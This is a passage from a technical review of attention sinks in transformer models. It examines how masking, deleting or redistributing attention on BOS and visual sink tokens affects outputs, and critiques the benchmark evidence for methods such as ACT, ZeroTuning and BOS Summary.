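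Masking the sink for 553 prompts changed a standard score for how well the image matches the text by −0.0005, with an interval from −0.0017 to +0.0007. Wu and Summa conclude that the model does not need these sinks to follow the prompt. The images did change, and across their tests the perceptual shifts were about six times as large as those from masking the same number of random tokens. That comparison is less informative than it looks. In a sequence of more than 4,000 tokens, an even share of attention is below 0.025 percent, so masking a sink removes far more attention than masking a random token, and a larger shift is expected. A control that removed the same total attention from ordinary tokens would test whether sinks are special.

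They also used a gentler form of masking that adds log η to the sink's score, where η lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies the sink's term in the softmax by η, so its weight becomes

ησ / (1 − σ + ησ)

This edit moves little attention away from a strong sink unless η is small. If σ is 0.8, halving the sink's term lowers its weight only to 0.67, and lowering the weight to one half requires η = 0.25. A result that depends on partial masking should therefore be reported with the sink's remaining weight, because η alone is a poor measure of how much attention moved.

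### Larger change in one layer, smaller change at the end

Masking BOS in π0.5 changed the planned actions much less than zeroing its value did. Masking gives the remaining tokens more weight, and one possible reason for the smaller change is that their extra contribution happens to replace what BOS had supplied.

The study tested this in single layers, using the queries, keys and values of the unedited model. Let B be the BOS token's contribution to the layer's output, and C the extra contribution from the other tokens after renormalisation. Zeroing changes the output by −B, and masking changes it by C − B. If the other tokens made up for the loss of BOS, C would be close to B and masking would barely change the layer's output.

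The average length of the change was 5.67 for masking and 2.96 for zeroing. Masking disturbed a layer almost twice as much as zeroing did, but its median change in the final actions was less than a sixth as large as zeroing's. The averages leave out queries that gave BOS nearly all their attention in some head, because renormalising them is numerically unstable. They make up less than 3 percent of queries overall but about half of those in layer 1, where the BOS sink is strongest. The exact ratio is uncertain, but the result does not support the idea that the layer repairs itself.

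The later layers, which recompute their attention from the altered vectors, explain how the order can reverse. Some directions of change grow on the way to the output, while others shrink or cancel. For small edits, the effect on the final output is approximately

Σ_l J_l δ_l

where δ_l is the change made in layer l and J_l is a matrix that describes how the rest of the model transmits it. The length of δ_l alone does not determine the length of J_l δ_l.

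As an invented example, suppose a layer's output has two coordinates, and the later layers shrink changes in the first to a hundredth of their size and pass on changes in the second unaltered. Masking changes the layer's output by (5.6, 0.02), and zeroing changes it by (1, 2.8). Masking makes the larger local change (length 5.6 against 3.0), but it moves the final output by only 0.06, while zeroing moves it by 2.8.

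Real edits are often too large for this approximation, and π0.5 also repeats the calculation over ten refinement steps. Zeroing may also have such a strong effect because BOS supplies nearly the same vector regardless of the input, as the replacement experiment suggests, so zeroing it would shift every plan consistently. The change from masking also depends on the other tokens, so it varies more and might partly cancel out. The study did not test this explanation, and states only that its local measurements do not determine how the changes propagate.

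The error formulas for dropping and renormalising have the same limit, so they cannot predict whether masking will do more harm than zeroing. The answer may also differ between models. Shrinking the first token's value raised perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B, but zeroing the BOS value helped this robot.

### Mixing in Gemma 7B

In language models, researchers have more often deleted BOS from the prompt. Barbero and colleagues did this in Gemma 7B to test their claim that sinks limit how far information spreads between tokens. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and measured how much each token's vector changed in every layer. Without BOS, the edit changed the other tokens' vectors much more. The attention maps of four sample heads also became smoother, with weight spread over more tokens.

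Their explanation follows the routes a change can take between tokens. In each layer, information can move from one token to another through attention or stay where it is. They prove that the effect of a small change is at most a constant times the sum, over all such routes, of the product of the attention weights along each route. A sink reduces the weights between ordinary tokens and so reduces these products.

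The same bound shows why masking sinks in many layers could have a large effect. With a sink mass of 0.8, the rescaling makes a route with one attention step 5 times as strong, one with two steps 25 times, and one with three steps 125 times. These products are only an upper limit on the effect. The proof also treats the attention weights as fixed when a token changes, although in a real model they change too.

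The Gemma experiment is consistent with this account but does not rule out other explanations. It uses only one pair of paragraphs. Gemma also normally receives BOS at the start of a prompt, so deleting the token gives the model an unfamiliar input, which might make its vectors less stable for reasons other than mixing. Masking the BOS scores in a few layers, while leaving the token in place, would test mixing more directly.

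In the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, a weaker sink did not always mean worse predictions. For one model, the training texts began with BOS and tokens could attend only within their own document. Removing BOS at inference lowered its share of sink heads from 83.3 to 50.2 percent but raised the loss only from 2.67 to 2.68. By contrast, the model whose loss rose to 7.56 lost its sink completely.

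### A sink that forms again

In some models, deleting BOS affects only the first layers. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same short texts with and without BOS. They measured the loss and the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention.

| Model | BOS | Sink heads, all layers | Sink heads, third layer onward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
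| Llama 3.1 8B | Kept | 93.69% | 95.39% | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Deleted | 89.40% | 95.35% | 2.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Kept | 90.32% | 91.53% | 3.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Deleted | 79.49% | 90.85% | 3.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Kept | 87.45% | 87.91% | 2.44 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Deleted | 1.87% | 1.92% | 2.39 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of sink heads, averaged over all layers, falls by only about 4 points. The published averages imply that this drop comes from the first two layers, with the share falling from about 37 percent to zero in the first and from about 99 percent to zero in the second. It then returns to its usual level in later layers.

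According to Peng and colleagues, the recovery happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. Later tokens average several values that partly cancel. In Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the output of the first attention layer had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward parts of the first two layers (the sub-networks that process each token separately) respond to this difference by turning the first token's vector into a very long one that points in nearly the same direction whatever the word is. Heads in later layers then use the first token as a sink.

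If an analyst deletes BOS from Llama to get cleaner maps, then from the third layer onward a new sink appears on the first word. This new sink may be more misleading than the original one, because readers can easily ignore attention to a marker but may assume that attention to a real word is meaningful.

Mistral's sink did not return, and its loss fell slightly. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral relies on the BOS embedding because it uses sliding-window attention, which prevents distant tokens from attending to the start of the text. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly by training otherwise identical models with and without a sliding window. Their texts were at most 64 tokens long, so the results may not apply to long prompts, where Barbero and colleagues expect sinks to matter more.

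The Llama and Mistral results rule out using the presence of a sink to measure how much removing BOS harms a model. Without BOS, Llama kept its sink in nearly every layer but predicted text slightly worse. Mistral lost its sink and predicted text slightly better. The small model of Barbero and colleagues also lost its sink, but it largely failed.

### The source of GPT-2's sink

GPT-2 builds its sink in another way. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the version with 124 million parameters, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Each head also adds a fixed vector b, called the query bias, to every query. If q_i is the query before this addition, the score (before dividing by √d) is

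(q_i + b) · k_j = q_i · k_j + b · k_j

The second term does not depend on the query, so a token whose key aligns with b gets a higher score from every other token. In GPT-2 that token is the first one. The first layer's feed-forward network gives the vector for position 1 extremely large values in three coordinates, which the heads' key matrices and query biases turn into a high score.

They tested each part by changing it in the running model, using 300 texts of 40 tokens each from reviews, mathematics problems and code. The table shows the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, across the heads in layers 4 to 11.

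| Change | Attention to first position | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| First position given the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Processed position signals swapped between positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Three matching columns of the key matrices set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
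| Three random columns set to zero | 0.563 | 100% |

The identity of the first token makes almost no difference to the sink. Deleting a marker from the start of GPT-2's input should therefore leave a sink on the next token, because that token then receives the vector for position 1. Changing that vector nearly removes the sink. Setting the query biases to zero leaves almost half of it, so something besides those biases must also contribute.

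Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that methods for removing sinks may have to be specific to the architecture. Other models have sinks without query biases, without feed-forward networks or without position vectors, so none of these parts is necessary for a sink. Setting query biases to zero, for example, cannot weaken the sink in a model that has no query biases. A model trained without one of these parts may also learn a sink through another mechanism.

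The experiments measured attention, not the quality of GPT-2's predictions, so they show what produces the sink but not whether GPT-2 would predict better without it. GPT-2 is also small, and larger models may combine several mechanisms.

Masking the sink's attention scores or editing its keys doesn't require tracing the whole circuit, because each of these circuits works by giving the sink a high attention score. The edit still has to target the right token at each layer. In Llama without BOS, the sink is the first word, and only from the third layer onward.

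## Redistributing sink attention in language models

Masking removes all of a sink's attention, while attention calibration usually moves only part of it to other tokens during inference. Several teams have reported that such edits improve language models' accuracy, but this does not by itself show that the edited weights better reflect which tokens matter in the text.

### The factor behind redistribution

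Take a row with sink mass σ and multiply the weight of each sink by β, a number between 0 and 1. This frees (1 − β)σ of the attention. If the other tokens share it in proportion to the weights they already have, token j receives a fraction α_ij / (1 − σ) of it, and its new weight is

α_ij + (1 − β)σ · α_ij / (1 − σ) = α_ij (1 − βσ) / (1 − σ)

When the sink's weight is reduced from σ to βσ, every other weight grows by the same factor, so the ratios among them stay the same while their total rises from 1 − σ to 1 − βσ. With σ = 0.9 and β = 0.4, the sink's weight falls to 0.36 and the total for the other tokens rises from 0.10 to 0.64, a factor of 6.4. If the sink's value vector is short, the main effect is to make the head's output about six times as large.

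In terms of m, the renormalised average of the other tokens' values, the new output is

o′ = βσ v_s + (1 − βσ) m = β o + (1 − β) m

The head's output under score masking is also m, so redistribution moves the output part of the way from its original value to m. In the "cat" example, setting β = 0.4 changes the output from (0.46, 0.24) to (1.32, 0.82), making it three times as long.

The edit also stops a head from being idle. The head's non-sink mass, which gates its output, becomes 1 − βσ, so it is always at least 1 − β. With β = 0.4, the non-sink mass rises from 0.02 to 0.61 in the nearly idle row A from earlier, and from 0.80 to 0.92 in the active row B. If the sink's value vector is zero, the difference in output between the two rows shrinks from a factor of 40 to about 1.5.

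### Attention Calibration (2024)

*Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this edit to sinks that appear after the first token, in a method called the Attention Calibration Technique (ACT).

ACT first averages the attention each token receives in a head and counts the token as a sink if the average exceeds 5/N, where N is the number of tokens in the input. This limit is five times an even share, or 0.05 in a prompt of 100 tokens. In Llama2-7B-chat, on 100 examples from each of 18 datasets, the first token accounted for 48.2 percent of the cases above the limit, full stops for 28.5 percent and line breaks for 18.9 percent. The word "Answer", which ends many of the prompts, accounted for another 1.3 percent. The rule uses only the amount of attention a token receives, so it does not distinguish sinks from tokens that are useful to many queries.

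ACT leaves the first token's weight unchanged because Xiao and co-workers had found that models need to keep that token when they process long texts. It multiplies the weights of later sinks by β = 0.4 and distributes the freed attention among the non-sink tokens in proportion to their weights. (The published formula has a reversed sign and would lower the non-sink weights, but the intention is clear from the text.) Sparing the first token makes the edit milder. For example, if the first token has 0.70 of a row's attention, later sinks have 0.20 and non-sink tokens have 0.10, ACT frees 0.12 and multiplies the non-sink weights by 2.2. Applying β to all the sinks would multiply the non-sink weights by 6.4.

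To choose which heads to edit, Yu and colleagues excluded the first two layers and the last, where attention looks different, and tested the edit on one head at a time with MMLU. Accuracy rose for about 77 percent of the heads and fell by as much as 0.39 points for others. ACT therefore selects heads using 1,000 labelled examples from each dataset in a group of similar tasks. It edits each head separately and keeps those where accuracy improves, then edits all the selected heads together at inference. ACT doesn't change the model's parameters, but it needs labelled data to choose among hundreds of heads.

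On seven multiple-choice datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy rose by 1.72 points for Llama2-7B-chat, 2.61 for the 13B version, 3.79 for Mistral-7B and 7.30 for Llama-30B. About two thirds of the 13B model's gain came from one dataset, COPA, where accuracy rose from 77 to 89 percent. Average accuracy on text classification rose by 0.74 to 5.12 points, depending on which of the four models was used. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the share of questions that Llama2-7B-chat answered exactly right rose from 31.64 to 41.78 percent.

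Gains on MMLU were much smaller, between 0.32 and 1.09 points in four models. GPT-J gained the most, rising from 26.53 to 27.62 percent, still close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Adding worked examples to the prompt usually reduced the benefit. For Llama2-13B-chat, the average gain in text classification fell from 3.16 points with no examples to 0.64 with five.

The variations that Yu and colleagues tried on Llama2-7B-chat are more informative than the headline gains.

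| Change to attention | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.50 |
| ACT, with proportional sharing | 46.82 |
| Freed attention shared equally | 46.49 |
| Freed attention given only to the question | 46.10 |
| Freed attention given only to the answer choices | 45.24 |
| Reverse of ACT (attention moved to the sinks) | 46.21 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 44.89 |
| Temperature 1/1.1 | 44.06 |

Only proportional sharing beat the unedited model. Equal sharing, which makes the other weights more alike, removed the gain. Giving the attention to the question or the answer choices lowered accuracy, although those tokens might seem the most useful.

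Temperature changes did the most harm. A temperature of 1.1 divides the scores by 1.1 before the softmax, so a token with ten times the weight of another ends up with about eight times its weight. A temperature of 1/1.1 raises the ratio to about 12.6. Accuracy fell in both cases, which suggests that this model depends more on the ratios among tokens than on the total attention that later sinks receive.

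Yu and colleagues regard the poor result of increasing attention to sinks as support for reducing it. However, the increase lowered performance by only 0.29 points, and they do not report choosing heads separately for it. If they reused the heads in which reducing attention to sinks had helped, the comparison was biased against increasing it.

The amount of attention that ACT moved hardly mattered. Freeing 30 percent of the later sinks' attention (β = 0.7) raised accuracy by 0.27 points, and freeing 90 percent (β = 0.1) raised it by 0.15. The number of labelled examples had a clearer effect, evidently because ACT needs enough of them to find the right heads. With 300 examples per dataset, accuracy was 46.50 percent, the same as without ACT. It rose to 46.56 percent with 600 examples, 46.82 with 1,000 and 46.91 with all of them.

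The models ACT was tested on are now several generations old. The method also needs the full grid of attention weights, which fast attention software does not return. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, retested ACT on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Average accuracy on seven classification tasks rose only slightly, from 59.73 to 60.11 percent. Accuracy rose from 73.2 to 85.0 percent on SST-2, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative, but fell from 69.6 to 58.6 percent on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. They calibrated ACT with 500 labelled examples, fewer than ACT's own ablation suggests it needs, so these results may understate how well it works.

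### Adjusting the first token in either direction

ZeroTuning, the method that Han and colleagues propose instead, edits the sink that ACT spares. It multiplies the first token's weight by γ and then divides the whole row by its new sum. This is the partial masking that Wu and Summa used in image generators, with γ in place of η, except that γ can also be greater than 1, which gives the sink more attention. With a single sink at the first position, each of the other tokens now has the weight

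α_ij / (1 − σ + γσ)

β and γ have different effects at the same value. At σ = 0.9, β = 0.4 lowers the sink's weight to 0.36, while γ = 0.4 lowers it only to 0.78 and multiplies the other weights by 2.2. To match β = 0.4, γ would have to be about 0.06.

A γ below 1 increases the absolute differences between the other tokens' attention weights, and a γ above 1 reduces them. Han and colleagues describe these effects as sharpening and flattening attention, but in their equations the proportions among those weights stay the same. If the passage that answers a question has three times the weight of a distracting one, it still has three times the weight after the edit. Later layers may change that ratio because they receive different inputs, but the formula doesn't determine the direction of the change.

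They also prove that the edit changes the difference between two ordinary tokens more when the sink is larger, and conclude that sinks are natural points of control. The proof holds the original difference fixed as the sink grows, whereas in a real row a larger sink leaves less attention for everything else. If the proportions among the other tokens stay fixed instead, their total changes by

|γ − 1| σ(1 − σ) / (1 − σ + γσ)

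which is greatest at σ = 1 / (1 + √γ). For γ = 0.6, the edit moves the most attention when the sink has 0.56 of the row, and only about a tenth as much when it has 0.98. Moderate ZeroTuning therefore leaves a nearly idle head nearly idle, while multiplying the sink by a fixed β and giving away the rest would force that head open.

To choose the heads, ZeroTuning changes the first token's weight in each one separately and records how accuracy changes on 500 labelled examples. It groups the heads by whether accuracy improves with more or less attention to the first token, and keeps the larger group. By default it edits the top 40 percent of the heads it has identified, and it searches for the γ that gives the highest accuracy. With fast attention software, it scales the first token's key or the queries instead. Multiplying the key by c turns the score s into cs, which is equivalent to γ = exp((c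 − 1)s), so the strength of the edit varies from query to query. Han and colleagues report that the effect is similar in practice.

| Model | Classification (7 tasks) | Multiple choice (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.73 → 71.44 | 58.84 → 61.48 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.10 → 68.19 | 63.10 → 64.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 67.67 → 71.87 | 60.05 → 62.20 |

Whether it was better to raise or lower attention to the first token depended on the task. When Han and colleagues applied the same γ to every head, raising it improved results on SST-2, while lowering it improved results on BoolQ and LogiQA (a test of logical reasoning). The better direction also varied between heads in the same model. The SST-2 improvement suggests that attention to sinks is not simply wasted.

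The model tended to loop and repeat a single answer when γ was close to zero, and it followed complex instructions less well when γ was very large.

Some of ZeroTuning's classification gains probably come from the model following the answer format more often. Qwen-2-7B scored 13.0 percent on SUBJ, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50 percent, which suggests that it often gave answers that weren't permitted. ZeroTuning raised its score to 54.4 percent. In SST-2, Han and colleagues found cases where Llama answered "neutral" although the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative", and giving the first token more attention made it give a valid answer. On the same dataset, ZeroTuning corrected more than 80 percent of the errors in which the model's confidence was below 0.5, but almost none of those in which it was highly confident.

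A second version of ZeroTuning works without labels. It chooses γ to make the model's next-token predictions as concentrated as possible, averaged over many inputs. On five tasks it reached 67.02 percent, compared with 67.52 for the version with labels and 59.00 for the unedited model. Han and colleagues chose γ using the test questions themselves, without their answers. The method still fits γ to each dataset, and it works only on average, because for a single uncertain question the predictions can be most concentrated on a wrong answer.

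ZeroTuning did less well in an independent test. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, added it to prompts that ask the model to reason step by step. Average accuracy was lower than with the prompts alone in three of four vision–language models, falling from 77.26 to 74.82 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B, but it rose by 0.6 and 1.3 points in two text models. Their search included a setting of 1, which should leave the model unchanged, so reliable selection should have avoided most of the losses. They selected the setting on a tenth of each dataset, which may have been too little.

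### Keeping or overriding the sink's share

ACT and ZeroTuning change the total attention that ordinary tokens receive but keep the ratios among them. Work on search has instead tested changing those ratios, with or without changing the total.

In dense retrieval, a model turns each passage into a single vector, which a search engine compares with the query's vector. The model reads the passage's vector from one position, called the pooling token. This token tends to attend mostly to the start of a passage, so searches often miss information that comes later. An earlier calibration method divides the passage into blocks and gives every block the same total attention, while preserving the attention ratios between tokens within each block. It also sets the pooling token's attention to itself equal to one block's share.

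Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, regard this self-attention as the row's sink mass and question whether a method should override it. If the token gives itself 0.85 and there are six shares, the override lowers its weight to 0.17 and multiplies the total for the passage by 5.6, the factor given by the redistribution formula with 1/6 in place of βσ. They compared the override with fixing the token's weight on itself at 0.3 and with keeping the weight the model gave it.

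The table shows the results at full strength, with blocks of 128 tokens and edits in the second half of the layers. The score measures how high the right passage ranks among the first ten retrieved. It is the harmonic mean of the scores for questions about the beginning, middle and end of passages, so a low score on any one of the three lowers the overall score.

| Pooling token's weight on itself | gte-multilingual-base | bge-m3-dense | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
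|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 78.66 | 79.09 | 76.49 |
| Overridden with one block's share | 77.63 | 77.21 | 79.23 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 77.87 | 68.73 | 77.88 |
| Kept | 80.46 | 78.18 | 79.02 |

The first two models use very different amounts of self-attention. In gte-multilingual-base, the pooling token gives itself 0.80 to 0.89 in the middle layers, while in bge-m3-dense it gives itself less than 0.11 throughout the second half of the network. Fixing the weight at 0.3 lowers it in the first model and raises it in the second, and both did worse than with their own weights. Michail and colleagues conclude that the distance from the model's own allocation matters more than the direction. That fits the comparisons within each model but not between them. Raising the weight by roughly 0.2 or 0.3 lowered bge-m3-dense's score by more than 10 points, while a larger reduction in the middle layers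 of gte-multilingual-base accompanied a loss of less than 1 point.

A pooling token may also be a special kind of sink. Its vector already contains information gathered from the passage in earlier layers, so its attention to itself could preserve that summary as well as absorb surplus attention.

In Qwen3-Embedding, which takes its embedding from the last token, keeping the pooling token's weight brought no consistent advantage. The usual first-position sink would lie in the first block, so all three variants may take attention away from it. Some of the attention that seems to favour the start of the passage could then be going to an ordinary sink, which keeping the pooling token's weight does not protect. A version that also protected the first token would test this.

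At half strength, the three variants scored within a point of one another in the first two models, and all did better than no calibration. Michail and colleagues then tested those two models with one half-strength setting, chosen on English passages, on a benchmark covering ten languages and 31 subject areas. When they kept the self-attention, ranking scores rose by 2.26, 0.60 and 1.20 points in three of the four comparisons and fell by 0.08 in the fourth. The scores also varied less with the position of the answer at every document length. They did not retune the setting for each language or model, so fitting to the task is less likely to explain these gains than it is for ACT.

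This is reasonable evidence for leaving a model's attention to sink tokens unchanged when the aim is to change how it treats ordinary tokens. It does not show that the calibrated map describes the original model better, since that model did favour the beginning of each passage.

### Changing what the sink carries

Because BOS can normally attend only to itself, its vector is almost the same for every prompt. BOS Summary, the method that Zhu and colleagues developed, lifts this restriction for BOS in one layer while the model reads the prompt. In that layer, the attention output for BOS changes from its own value vector to

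o_BOS = Σ_j α_BOS,j v_j

where the sum covers the whole prompt. The model adds this output to the BOS vector as usual. All other tokens follow the normal rule, and the method does not directly alter their attention to BOS. In later layers, however, BOS has different keys and values, so the other tokens attend to it differently and receive different content from it.

The new BOS vector holds information about the prompt. Zhu and colleagues matched it to the correct one of 500 inputs up to 68 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2 percent by chance. Attention to BOS fell in every model they examined. Most of the freed attention went to the image in the Gemma vision–language models, while almost all of it went to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL.

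Average accuracy was higher than with step-by-step prompting alone in all four vision–language models and both text models. The size of the gain did not track the drop in attention to BOS. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention to BOS fell by 2 percentage points, and the average score rose from 56.20 to 60.86. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell by 52 points, and the score rose from 77.26 to 78.62. The two models were tested on different benchmarks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gains come mainly from freeing attention from the sink.

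Llama's gain also looks smaller when compared with a direct prompt instead of step-by-step reasoning, which had lowered its scores on three of the four benchmarks. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, it scored 83.31 percent with a direct prompt, 78.62 with step-by-step reasoning and 84.01 with BOS Summary. On QuAC, which asks a series of questions about a text, it still scored lower with BOS Summary than with the direct prompt.

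For each model and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues chose which layer to edit using labelled examples from a tenth of the data, then tested on the rest. They also note that OutRo, an earlier method that changes the mask in a similar way, gained little from that change alone on questions about video and sound.

BOS Summary makes it risky to drop the BOS column from the attention map out of habit. In the original model, the column may have held little more than a fixed offset, but in the edited model it can carry information from the image and the question. Dropping it could therefore hide part of how the model gets that information. The edited Qwen3-VL's map looks cleaner because its sink is weaker, although the sink now holds more prompt-specific information.

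### From a better score to a better map

Even when redistributing sink attention improves accuracy on a task, the new attention weights describe only the altered model. To explain one of the original model's mistakes, an analyst needs the original attention map, including the sink, because the model used those weights when it made the mistake.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labels the SST-2 review "the lower your expectations, the more you'll enjoy it" as "positive", but the correct label is "negative". When Han and colleagues lower the first token's attention weight, the model gives an invalid answer. As they raise it, the model first becomes more confident in "positive" and then switches to "negative". Each setting produces different attention weights, and only the unedited weights come from the model that made the mistake. Choosing a map by its accuracy would here mean choosing one with more attention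 on the sink than the original.

In the first layer that ACT or ZeroTuning edits, proportional scaling preserves the order and ratios of the ordinary tokens' attention weights within each head's row, so the new map cannot rank those tokens any better. Summing rows or averaging heads can change the ranking, but only because the edit multiplied some rows by more than others.

The selection of heads may also explain the gains. If many small changes to a model help on one task and hurt on another, then trying one such change in hundreds of heads and keeping it only where it helps will often raise accuracy, even if the change has nothing to do with correcting attention. ACT's dependence on the number of labelled examples fits this explanation. A good control would run the same search on the same labelled data with an edit that leaves attention alone, such as making each head's output slightly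 larger or smaller.

As a partial control, Han and colleagues scaled attention to the second, third, middle and last tokens instead of the first, which helped less. The control is only partial because those tokens usually receive far less attention, so the same γ moves less of it. They also fine-tuned the model on the same 500 BoolQ examples with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. This raised accuracy from 69.6 to 81.2 percent, compared with 82.4 for ZeroTuning and 83.6 for both together. Few people would treat the fine-tuned model's attention map as a corrected map of the original, and ZeroTuning's accuracy gain is no better reason to treat its map that way.

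Even a perfect control for selection could not show that the original weights were wrong, because the same improvement is possible without changing them. Keep every attention weight in the row, multiply the sink's value vector by β and multiply every other value vector by (1 − βσ) / (1 − σ). The output is

σ (β v_s) + (1 − σ) · [(1 − βσ) / (1 − σ)] m = βσ v_s + (1 − βσ) m

which is exactly the output after redistribution. If a programmer makes this change wherever the other model redistributes attention, the two models will give the same answer to every question. With σ = 0.9 and β = 0.4, one map shows 0.90 on the sink and the other shows 0.36, and no benchmark score can favour either.

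## Redistributing attention among image tokens

A visual attention map can be laid over the image to show which regions receive the most attention. When a question is about a banana, attention to a blank wall looks like an obvious mistake, and this has made redistribution especially popular for vision–language models.

### Patches that stay bright for every word

In a vision–language model, a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into one vector per patch. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into tokens for a language model, which receives the system instructions, then the image tokens, then the question. Because the image comes before the question, the question and answer tokens can attend to every image token, but the image tokens cannot attend to the question. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used in most of the experiments below, divides each image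 into 24 × 24 patches and so has 576 image tokens.

A visual attention map shows one text token's attention weights on the 576 image tokens, arranged in a grid. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported that some irrelevant patches had high attention weights whatever the word, with the same patches standing out for "knife" and "cup". Earlier studies had found that vision-language models attend too little to the image compared with the text, so the attention on irrelevant patches seemed available to use elsewhere.

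The irrelevant patches lie in the background only slightly more often than image patches in general. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 90.5 percent of visual sinks fell outside the main object in one set of labelled photographs, compared with 82.9 percent of all image tokens. In a second set, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 percent. The patches' internal vectors are stronger evidence that they are sinks.

### Detecting sinks, choosing heads and moving attention

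Kang and colleagues found that the irrelevant patches have extremely large values in a few fixed coordinates, the same ones in which BOS has large values. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are coordinates 1415 and 2533 of 4,096, and they come from the underlying language model. For a token with vector x of length D, the detector calculates

φ(x) = max |x_d| / √((x_1² + … + x_D²) / D)

where the maximum covers only the sink coordinates. A token counts as a sink in a given layer if φ is at least 20. Since φ² / D is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in one coordinate, the threshold corresponds to about 10 percent. In the paper's illustration, a patch on the relevant object scored 5.8, or less than 1 percent, while BOS and an irrelevant patch both scored above 50, or more than 60 percent.

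For each text token, the next step selects heads that attend to the image. It discards heads that give less than 0.2 of their attention to image tokens in total. For each remaining head, it calculates the share of image attention that goes to ordinary patches and keeps the head if this share reaches a threshold ρ. Kang and colleagues set ρ to 0.8 for general questions, 0.5 for tests of hallucination (mentioning things that are not in the image) and 0.9 for tests of detailed vision. They do not modify the last layer.

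In the selected heads, the method takes 60 percent of the attention on every sink and shares it among the ordinary image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Unlike the redistribution described earlier for language models, it gives nothing to ordinary text tokens. If Ω is the attention taken from the sinks and V is the total on ordinary image tokens, each of those tokens gets the new weight

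α_ij (1 + Ω / V)

An invented head shows where the attention comes from.

| | BOS | Visual sinks | Other image tokens | Other text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| After | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.584 | 0.20 |

The head passes both filters because the image receives 0.30 of the head's attention and ordinary patches receive 87 percent of that share. The method then moves 0.324 of the head's attention to these patches, which multiplies their weights by 2.25. However, 0.30 of the attention moved comes from the BOS token and only 0.024 comes from visual sinks.

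This imbalance follows from how the method chooses heads. With ρ at 0.8, the visual sinks in a selected head can have at most a quarter as much attention as the other image tokens, so moving 60 percent of the sinks' attention to those tokens raises their attention by at most 15 percent. With ρ at 0.9, the limit is about 7 percent. Any larger increase must come from text sinks. The argument for the method relies on visual sinks being dispensable, but its effect in these settings may depend mostly on whether the model can do without some of its attention to BOS.

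### The masking test

To test whether visual sinks matter, Kang and colleagues masked the attention scores from every text query to the sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Performance hardly changed on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object appears in an image, whereas masking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it substantially. The sinks also contributed less to the text tokens than the average image token did, measured by attention weight times value-vector length.

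The random control is hard to interpret. If a layer has eight sinks, the control hides only eight of 576 patches, and it is surprising that losing so few would do much damage. Kang and colleagues note that they drew new random tokens in each layer, while the sinks stay mostly the same across layers, so the two conditions differ in more than the type of token. They also acknowledge that setting weights to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

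The test blocks only the direct route from sinks to text. Other image tokens could still attend to the sinks and pass that information to the text. POPE's questions are about single objects, so the result does not rule out that sinks help answer questions about the whole scene.

### Benchmark gains and ablations

Redistribution improved all six models on every benchmark that Kang and colleagues report. The table shows some of these results. GQA and VizWiz contain questions about images, MM-Vet has open-ended questions graded by GPT-4, and MMVP uses pairs of different images that a common vision encoder represents almost identically.

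| Model | GQA | VizWiz | MM-Vet | POPE (F1) | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 53.7 | 31.1 → 33.7 | 85.9 → 86.5 | 3.3 → 9.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.3 → 64.9 | 53.6 → 57.2 | 36.1 → 38.4 | 85.9 → 86.1 | 24.7 → 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.5 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 63.2 → 63.5 | 87.0 → 87.4 | 52.1 → 55.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63.2 → 63.5 | 63.0 → 65.1 | 60.0 → 61.2 | 86.9 → 87.5 | 51.3 → 56.7 |

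Most gains are small, and they are smaller still in the two stronger models. The team chose its settings on a random tenth of the test questions from a few benchmarks and reported scores on all of them, which may have raised the scores slightly. The result on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test graded by GPT-4, looks odd because every model's average score jumped from about 2.4 to above 4, yet the share of hallucinated answers fell by at most 5.9 points, and by only 0.6 in one model.

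The ablations on LLaVA-1.5-7B are more informative.

| Version | POPE (F1) | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.9 | 1495.5 | 31.1 |
| Attention moved to image tokens | 86.5 | 1513.8 | 33.7 |
| Attention moved to image and text tokens | 86.2 | 1503.9 | 33.5 |
| Attention moved to text tokens only | 70.3 | 1497.3 | 26.7 |
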